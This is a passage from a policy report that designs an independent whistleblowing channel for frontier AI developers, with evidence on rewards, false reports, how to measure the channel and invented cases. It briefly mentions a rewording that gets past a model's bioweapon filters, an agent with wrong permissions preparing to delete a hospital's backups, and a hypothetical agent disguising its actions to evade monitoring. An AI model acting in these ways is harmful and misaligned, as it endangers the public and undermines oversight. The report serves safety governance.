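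Surveys can also show what potential reporters say they want. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had experienced harassment favoured an independent body to report to, along with support and protection. The finding supports having an outside custodian, but it doesn't show how many more people would report to one.

### Paying people to report

Experiments on rewards have produced conflicting results. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory study of reporting lawbreaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. Financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval.

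For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin ran a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan education ministry could confidentially report whether their colleagues had come to work. Fiorin varied whether employees were paid for reporting an absence and whether they saw examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face. He found that rewards can backfire because some people object to being paid for harming others.

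The two results are compatible because the Afghan employees were reporting on a colleague whose pay or job might suffer, while the laboratory study concerned harm to the public. A reward for reporting that a company runs its tests without monitoring them might work as it did in the laboratory, but a reward for naming the engineer who misconfigured a test could discourage people who would have reported the mistake without a reward.

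Large rewards might also lead people to bypass their employer. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, who argue that oversized payments can discourage internal communication and so delay repairs. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for external reports in 2010. Some accounting complaints may have gone to the SEC instead, but the share could also have fallen because other complaints grew faster.

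Other objections to rewards are less well supported. Spagnolo and Nyrerod's *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* reviewed common claims in the European debate and found that many lacked empirical support or contradicted independent research.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that US financial regulators pay. This could work when a company breaks its published safety framework, but the San Francisco engineer would get nothing, because the overnight tests break no law and lead to no fine. A fund that covers lost pay and legal costs would suit that case better, and people who dislike being paid to report might accept it more easily.

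### False and mistaken reports

There is no good figure for how many reports are false. The closest common measure is the share of reports that investigators substantiate, meaning they find enough evidence to confirm the allegation. TechTarget's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) summarises hotline data on 2.15 million reports to 4,077 organisations in 2024 and puts the substantiation rate at a record 46%.

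Some of the other 54% may have been lies and others were honest mistakes, but some were true reports that the reporter could not prove or the company investigated badly. The organisations also judged complaints about themselves. Reports of retaliation had a low substantiation rate, which could mean that people often mistake ordinary decisions for retaliation, or that companies rarely admit to it.

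Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know who is telling the truth. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) found that easily obtained protection increased both true and fraudulent reports. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect. In a real company, a false accusation can bring a lawsuit or end a friendship, so people may be more or less tempted to lie than they were in the experiment.

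The Bangladesh researchers tested indirectly for lying. Workers who hoped to become supervisors might have falsely accused current ones to open up a post. Factories usually required eight years of schooling for promotion, so the researchers compared workers who had that much schooling with the rest and found no consistent difference in how they responded to garbling. About 9% of those in the garbling groups misunderstood at least one of two questions about how it worked. When the researchers counted these people's answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

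Their larger trial includes a more direct test, in which interviewers will ask about fatal accidents at the factory and the researchers will compare the answers with newspaper reports. An AI custodian could do the same by adding a question whose answer it already knows, such as whether a particular model had an outage that month. If many people got it wrong, the custodian should be cautious about the rest of the survey.

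Even groundless allegations can harm the accused. *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies* (Kuang, Lee and Qin, 2021) found that companies facing allegations to regulators paid significantly higher audit fees whether or not the allegations had substance. An individual manager may have more to lose, because a rumour can follow them to their next job.

Suppose the engineer is wrong about the overnight tests because another team has an automatic monitor that shuts the model down when it misbehaves. The custodian should check the facts before it names the manager to anyone who doesn't need to know. The manager should then hear the substance of the allegation and have a chance to answer it, unless that would expose the engineer or lead someone to destroy evidence. Someone who doesn't report to the engineer or the manager should decide what happened. If the monitor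 works, the custodian should tell everyone who heard the allegation that it was mistaken and give the manager a written record.

The engineer should keep full protection because the belief was honest and reasonable. Only someone who knew their report was false should lose protection, and the custodian should need clear evidence that they knew. Treating every unproven report as a lie would frighten off honest reporters too.

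### Why a low count can mean safety or fear

Suppose that two AI companies each employ 1,000 people. In a year the first company's staff report four hazards, while the second's report 20. The first looks safer, but the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = hazards that staff notice × share of those hazards that they report

Staff at the first company may have noticed 40 hazards and reported 4 of them, while staff at the second may have noticed 25 and reported 20. The second company would then have five times as many reports despite having fewer hazards.

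A second source of information can separate the two explanations. Say that outside auditors inspect both companies without seeing the reports, and find ten hazards at each. Staff had already reported one of the ten at the first company and eight at the second. If the auditors' findings are typical, the reporting rates are 10% and 80%. Dividing the reports by these rates gives the estimated number of hazards:

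first company: 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40

second company: 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25

Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Ten hazards are too few for a precise answer, and the method assumes that auditors and staff find problems independently. If both tend to notice the obvious ones, the true number of hazards is higher than the estimate. The external auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the September accord could collect this information if the companies let them see matters that nobody has reported.

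Year-to-year changes are just as easy to misread. If a company normally receives about 12 reports a year, chance alone will often move the count by three or four. A fall from 12 to eight is therefore no reason to conclude that the company has become safer or that employees have become more afraid to report.

### Measures to use together

No single measure can show whether a channel works, so the custodian should compare several.

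| Measure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Whether people use the channel | Both safety and fear lower it |
| Garbled staff survey | How many people feel pressure or have kept quiet | Small groups give unreliable estimates |
| Test reports | Whether reports reach someone who handles them properly | They can't show whether real staff would report |
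| Response times | Whether the custodian keeps its promises | A quick acknowledgement may lead to nothing |
| Share substantiated | The quality of reports and investigations | An organisation can reject complaints about itself |
| Retaliation after six and twelve months | What reporting cost people | Those worst affected may not reply |
| Incidents found elsewhere | How much the channel misses | Auditors may overlook the same hazards as staff |

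A survey is the most direct way to find out whether people are afraid to report. Besides asking about pressure, the custodian can ask whether people saw a hazard in the past six months and whether they kept quiet about it. When there are few reports, few silent witnesses suggest a safe company, while many suggest that people are afraid to use the channel, don't know about it or think it is pointless.

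To test the channel, someone outside its staff submits a realistic but invented concern and records what happens. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) similarly investigated company hotlines in the field. The tester might describe an unwatched model to see whether staff ask about immediate danger, or include a revealing detail to see whether it reaches the manager. A test report should never accuse a real person. The head of the channel should know that tests take place but not when, and the tester should end each one before anybody contacts a company or regulator.

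The custodian should measure the time to a first human reply, to a decision and to a repair. Averages can hide the worst delays. If nine urgent reports get an answer in two hours and the tenth waits 20 days, the median is still two hours. The share answered within the promised 24 hours is 90%, which at least shows that one report was late.

To detect retaliation, the custodian should ask reporters after six months and again after a year about dismissal, pay, equity, promotion and changes in their work. People also leave AI companies for other reasons, so the custodian should compare reporters' departures with general turnover figures. Asking the employer for the reporters' personnel files would reveal their names. Suppose four of 20 reporters have left within a year, while the normal rate is 10%, or two in 20. At that rate, four or more would leave about 13% of the time, so this is a reason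 to look at each case but not proof of retaliation.

Even a year of follow-up may be too short. Adams-Prassl and others, cited by VoxDev, found that people who reported violence by a co-worker had lower employment and earnings for at least five years. The violence itself may have caused some of that loss. An AI custodian could still offer to check on reporters later, if they agree to let it keep their contact details until then.

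None of these measures should become a target by itself. A custodian that has to raise its substantiation rate can turn away difficult reports, and a company that has to raise its number of reports can encourage trivial ones.

### What the custodian can publish

Test results and response times are the safest to publish because the custodian can give them for the whole channel without naming any company. It can also publish company-wide survey estimates with margins of error, but not individual answers.

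Counts of reports need more care. Even if the custodian keeps to fixed dates and leaves out any figure below five, readers may be able to calculate the missing figure. If the custodian publishes an industry total of 43, and the separate figures for five of the six companies add up to 41, readers can work out that the sixth had two. To prevent this, the custodian would have to give the total as a range or leave out a second company's figure.

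The channel should publish substantiation rates only for groups of companies, unless one company has many reports. Retaliation figures should always cover several companies and perhaps several years. If the channel disclosed that one of a company's six reporters lost their job, colleagues could identify that person.

Publishing how many of the hazards auditors found at a company had also been reported by staff can help managers identify a reporter. If the custodian announces that staff had reported one of ten hazards, the managers responsible for those ten will start wondering which one it was and who knew about it. The custodian can instead publish the share across the whole industry and give the company's own figure only to the auditors.

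## A worked design for a frontier AI company

No AI developer yet has a channel that combines an outside custodian, a choice of release rules and tested anonymity. This section proposes a design for an imaginary California developer with 3,000 staff and annual revenue above $500 million. The design's costs, deadlines and pass marks are illustrative.

Two separate bodies receive reports. Insiders report to a new non-profit custodian, because few would trust a recipient that the company controls. The company reports its own near misses to NIST, the US standards institute, which has technical expertise and can't fine the company. This separation prevents a company that reports a near miss from finding out whether one of its staff has already reported it.

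### The custodian, its money and its lawyers

The custodian employs eight people, mostly former AI engineers, who take turns on call at night. Including lawyers' fees, the custodian costs $3 million a year, or $1,000 per company employee. The company pays three years' funding in advance into a trust and can't take it back, so it can't cut the custodian's funding to punish an unwelcome report. One year's funding stays in reserve. Charitable donors pay for a separate legal defence fund, because reporters may need to sue the company.

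Nobody on the custodian's board works for the company or owns its shares. One reason for this rule is the firings at OpenAI, which *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats as a warning against self-policing. Staff elect two of the seven members by secret ballot. Pilots had organisations to negotiate with NASA for them, but Wei and Heim point out that unions hardly exist in the AI industry.

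Every report goes first to an outside law firm that represents the reporter. Attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice, so reporters confirm that they are asking for it, as users of Psst's online safe do. The custodian's analysts work under the lawyers' direction, which gives the analysts' notes the best chance of being privileged too. A second firm represents the custodian, whose interests in court may differ from the reporter's.

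The company also signs a contract that every employee and contractor can enforce. In it, the company promises not to search for anyone who reports through the channel, cancel their equity or use confidentiality agreements against them. The contract counts isolating someone as retaliation, as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) already does.

### The intake form

Before the form opens, a notice tells anyone on a work device or network to leave and come back on a personal one. Psst's *Safe* page carries a similar notice, because an employer may already have logged the visit.

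| Field | What the reporter enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | A tick to request it | Supports privilege |
| Danger | Within days, continuing, could recur, or none | Sets the deadline |
| Failed safeguards | All that apply, from a public list of 30 | Finds matches between differently worded reports |
| Model and month | The public model name | Gives analysts a starting point |
| Exact date | Optional, in a separate box | Investigators may need it, but readers don't |
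| What happened | Up to 150 words | Short texts are harder to trace to an author |
| Source | Saw it, did it or heard about it | Shows what follow-up questions could establish |
| Witnesses | How many, and who has objected openly | Helps estimate the risk of identification |
| Evidence | A description, but no files | Files can contain hidden marks and trade secrets |
| Employment | Anonymous proof | Keeps out strangers |
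| Release | One of four choices | Leaves most of the control with the reporter |
| Emergency | Consent to release without a name | Lawyers normally need a client's consent |
| Lost contact | Release or destroy | Covers reports that involve no danger |
| Name | Optional | Some reporters are safer on the record |

Reporters should also avoid mentioning their own projects. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified 80% of journal reviewers who had cited their own work, but only 17% of those who hadn't.

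The reporter can prove employment through a site such as LinkedIn that has already checked their work email. Trapp describes a prototype browser tool that proves employment this way while hiding the person's name and full email address. It runs on the reporter's device, so the employer sees nothing. Former staff can use it too if they verified their work email before leaving.

### Release choices and replies

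The reporter chooses one of these options:

- release the report now;
- wait for one other report, since a higher threshold would rarely work in a small team;
- wait for a date or event, such as leaving the company;
- keep a private, dated record that only the reporter can open.

To catch urgent reports, the lawyers read everything except private records as soon as it arrives. The routing table below limits how long each report can wait. When that time runs out, a lawyer releases the facts without the reporter's name. If nobody is in danger, the reporter can renew the wait instead.

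The narrow emergency exception for serious harm lets the duty officer and an outside specialist override these choices after trying for up to four hours to reach the reporter. Someone who won't consent to this can still keep a private record.

Each reporter receives a random passphrase for an encrypted mailbox. The custodian can't alert an anonymous reporter to a new message, so the form's last page lists when to check the mailbox. The schedule is after two hours and then every six hours for urgent reports, and every Friday for others. The mailbox also holds a signed, dated receipt that the reporter can save as proof for a later retaliation claim, so the custodian can delete its own copy of the report.

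### Who sees each record, and when it goes

| Record | Who can see it | When the custodian deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Nobody | It never records one |
| Name and contact details | The reporter's lawyer | When the case closes |
| Original report | The lawyer and one analyst | 30 days after the case closes |
| Mailbox | The lawyer and the reporter | 13 months after the case closes, to allow checks for retaliation |
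| Warning to the company | One independent director | After three years |
| Details for checking | Outside evaluators or a regulator | 30 days after the case closes |
| Public summary | Everyone | Never |
| Private record | The reporter | After two years without a login |

Law firms often keep client files for years, so the firm's agreement with each reporter has to follow the same deletion timetable where professional rules allow. Deletion also has to be routine, because the custodian can't lawfully destroy a record after a court has demanded it.

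The independent director chairs the board's safety committee. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern an internal channel independently of executives and company lawyers. If a report accuses this director, another director receives it.

The evaluators are outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping them there continuously. This would help protect reporters because evaluators who examine logs every day can check the night of an incident without making a special request that could point to the reporter. But it works only if the evaluators actually have that access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

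### Routing a report

A report counts as easy to trace if a well-informed manager, guessing who filed it, would give the actual reporter at least a one-in-five chance. The lawyer estimates that chance from the number of witnesses and whether the reporter has already objected.

| Danger | Likely witnesses | Easy to trace? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within days | Any number | Either | Warn someone who can stop it within 24 hours |
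| Continuing | One or two | Yes | Arrange legal protection, then warn the company within seven days |
| Continuing | Three or more | Yes | Ask the evaluators to check during routine work, then warn the company within seven days |
| Continuing | Three or more | No | Offer matching for up to seven days, then release |
| Could recur | One or two | Yes | Wait up to 90 days for an audit or staff change that hides the source |
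| Could recur | Three or more | Either | Offer matching for up to 90 days, then release |
| None | One or two | Yes | Release on a date or event within a year |
| None | Three or more | Either | Offer matching for a year, with renewal |

The reporter can always choose a faster route. The three invented cases below show how the table works.

### A skipped test known to six people

The developer's published safety framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks. One team launches a model without running the test but records the test as complete. It runs the test a week later and the model passes, so nobody is in immediate danger, but the team could do the same again. Six people know, and none has objected openly.

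- **Day 1:** A tester files a report and chooses to wait for a match.
- **Day 2:** The lawyer confirms that breaking the company's own framework breaks state law, so the law protects the tester for reporting it.
- **Day 53:** An engineer on the team ticks the same failed safeguard. A different lawyer contacts the engineer.
- **Day 60:** Both lawyers are satisfied that the reports are genuine, and both reporters agree to release.
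- **Day 62:** The director learns that a team recorded a required test as complete before running it. The evaluators start checking every launch from the past year.
- **Day 80:** They find the false record. The company corrects it and changes its software so that nobody can approve a launch without the test results.

The company learns what happened but not how many people reported it. If managers think one of the six reported it, each has a one-in-six chance of being the reporter. If they knew that two did, each person's chance would be one in three, so the lawyers don't mention the match. The second report still helps because either reporter can support the other if the company identifies one of them.

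If the company had ignored the warning, the lawyers could have gone to the attorney general with the reporters' consent. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### A flawed release known to two people

A model is due for release on Friday. A staff evaluator has found that a simple change of wording gets past the filters that block help with making biological weapons. The only other person who knows is the manager who decided to release the model anyway.

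- **Monday, 9 pm:** The evaluator files a report from home and ticks "within days".
- **Monday, 10 pm:** The duty lawyer warns that the manager will know at once who reported it. Staying anonymous would gain little, so the lawyer suggests giving the attorney general the evaluator's name in confidence.
- **Tuesday, 8 am:** The evaluator agrees. The lawyer sends the details to the director and the attorney general.
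- **Tuesday, 3 pm:** The outside evaluators reproduce the flaw.
- **Wednesday:** The board's safety committee postpones the release. The repair takes nine days.

The lawyer includes the attorney general because SB 53 protects disclosures to that office but not to a non-profit custodian. The law covers the evaluator because their job is to assess this kind of risk.

The company learns everything about the flaw and, in practice, who reported it. Two weeks later, the manager stops inviting the evaluator to launch meetings. Excluding the evaluator breaks the company's contract, and the dated receipt shows that the exclusion began after the report. The committee gives the evaluator a different manager, but no contract can stop the first manager from privately discouraging a future employer from hiring the evaluator.

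If the evaluator had refused to let the lawyer act, the duty officer and the specialist could have used the emergency exception. They would have left out the evaluator's name, but the manager would still have known who it was. The exception would have exposed an evaluator who had asked for silence, which is the harshest result this design can produce.

### A near miss that the company reports itself

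An engineer gives a maintenance agent the wrong permissions, and it prepares to delete a hospital's backup files. A colleague notices and stops the agent before it deletes anything.

- **Day 1:** The company preserves the logs and tells the hospital.
- **Day 2:** Its lawyers decide that this was not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent hid nothing. They record their reasons.
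- **Day 3:** The company sends NIST the bare facts.
- **Day 10:** It warns other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Two of them find the same unsafe default setting in a tool that all three use.
- **Day 30:** The company sends NIST a full analysis. Agents now need a second person's approval to delete backups, and the engineer who made the mistake keeps their job.

If the agent had disguised its actions to get past the company's monitoring, the company might have had to report the incident to the state as well. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for such reports.

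The company learns from the other developers that the tool was at fault as well as its own engineer. The hospital may still sue or cancel its contract, and no special privilege covers the analysis. Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. The company should therefore keep the facts and its staff's explanations in separate documents, in case a future law protects the explanations.

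### The same cases under other release rules

| Case | Immediate release | Matching with no time limit | Fixed 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | The company learns two months sooner, from one reporter without support | The same result, but without the engineer the report might never come out | The company learns a month later |
| Flawed release | The same result | The model goes out with the flaw, because the only other witness approved it | The warning arrives 12 weeks after release |
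| Near miss | Other developers learn a week sooner, from less carefully checked facts | They learn nothing until another company reports a similar event | They use the unsafe setting for almost three more months |

Immediate release works well in all three cases if the tester is willing to report alone. The design offers matching because many people in the tester's position would say nothing without it.

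### Trials before launch

The custodian runs these trials with invented reports before it accepts real ones.

| Trial | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by outsiders | Researchers with web access, the best public AI models and a list of 3,000 staff try to name the authors of 60 public summaries | No correct names |
| Identification by colleagues | People who know each author's team of six try to pick the author from the warning sent to the company | No more than 15 correct out of 60 |
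| Mock court order | A retired judge demands everything about five of 20 reports | Within 24 hours, the custodian stops deleting those files and warns their authors. It hands over nothing about the other 15, and no name that it should already have deleted |
| Planted reports | Security specialists with genuine proof of employment file 20 false reports to find out who has complained | They don't learn of a single real report, and at least 18 of 20 honest pairs still match |
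| Loss of funding | The company and the donors stop paying on the same day | The reserve lasts 12 months. Within 30 days, each open case moves to a successor with the reporter's consent, or the custodian destroys it. No urgent reply is late |

For the identification trials, 60 former AI employees, grouped into ten invented teams of six, write one report each. The 60 should include people who have published a lot, because AI models recognise familiar authors more easily. If the outsiders name nobody correctly, the custodian can be about 95% confident that the outsiders' true success rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁶⁰ is 4.6%.

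Colleagues choosing at random from six people would be right about ten times in 60. They would score above 15 only about 3% of the time, so a higher score suggests that the warnings reveal something about who the reporter is. A score of 15 or less doesn't rule out a small leak.

These trials adapt the "motivated intruder" test from *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and who searches public sources and questions people who might know. The ICO doesn't treat a correct educated guess as a disclosure of personal data. That standard is too lenient for a reporting channel, where a manager can punish someone on a guess, so the trials count every correct guess as a disclosure.

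The custodian should repeat the identification trials whenever a much stronger AI model comes out. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues tested, compared with 17% for a model that Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

The planted-report trial needs both of its pass criteria because a custodian that never matched anyone would also reveal nothing to the specialists. If the channel fails any trial, the custodian fixes the fault and repeats the trial with new reports before launch.

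### What one company can do alone

A developer could adopt most of this design on its own by paying for the custodian, signing the contract with its staff, appointing the director, admitting the evaluators and reporting its own near misses. It might not need to create an organisation from scratch, since Psst's lawyers already offer anonymous, privileged first consultations, according to AIWI.

Some parts of this design work only if several companies join. If the custodian serves only one company, every public summary reveals the reporter's employer, so it should publish case summaries only after at least three have joined. Sharing warnings about near misses also requires other developers to promise to use the warnings only for safety. Getting companies to join may be hard. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part in the confidential close-call scheme, and that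 some left because they thought it was ineffective. There are far fewer frontier AI developers to persuade, but each refusal would leave a larger share of the industry outside the scheme.

Other parts of the design need new laws that protect every worker who reports a lawful danger, give reports to an approved custodian the same protection as reports to the attorney general, and keep a company's safety analysis out of customers' lawsuits. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whom an employer wrongly believes to be whistleblowers, which would help the four silent witnesses to the skipped test. Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress in August 2026 to expand the current proposals. Until a law passes, the company's contract may be the main protection for an infrastructure engineer in California who reports a lawful but dangerous test.
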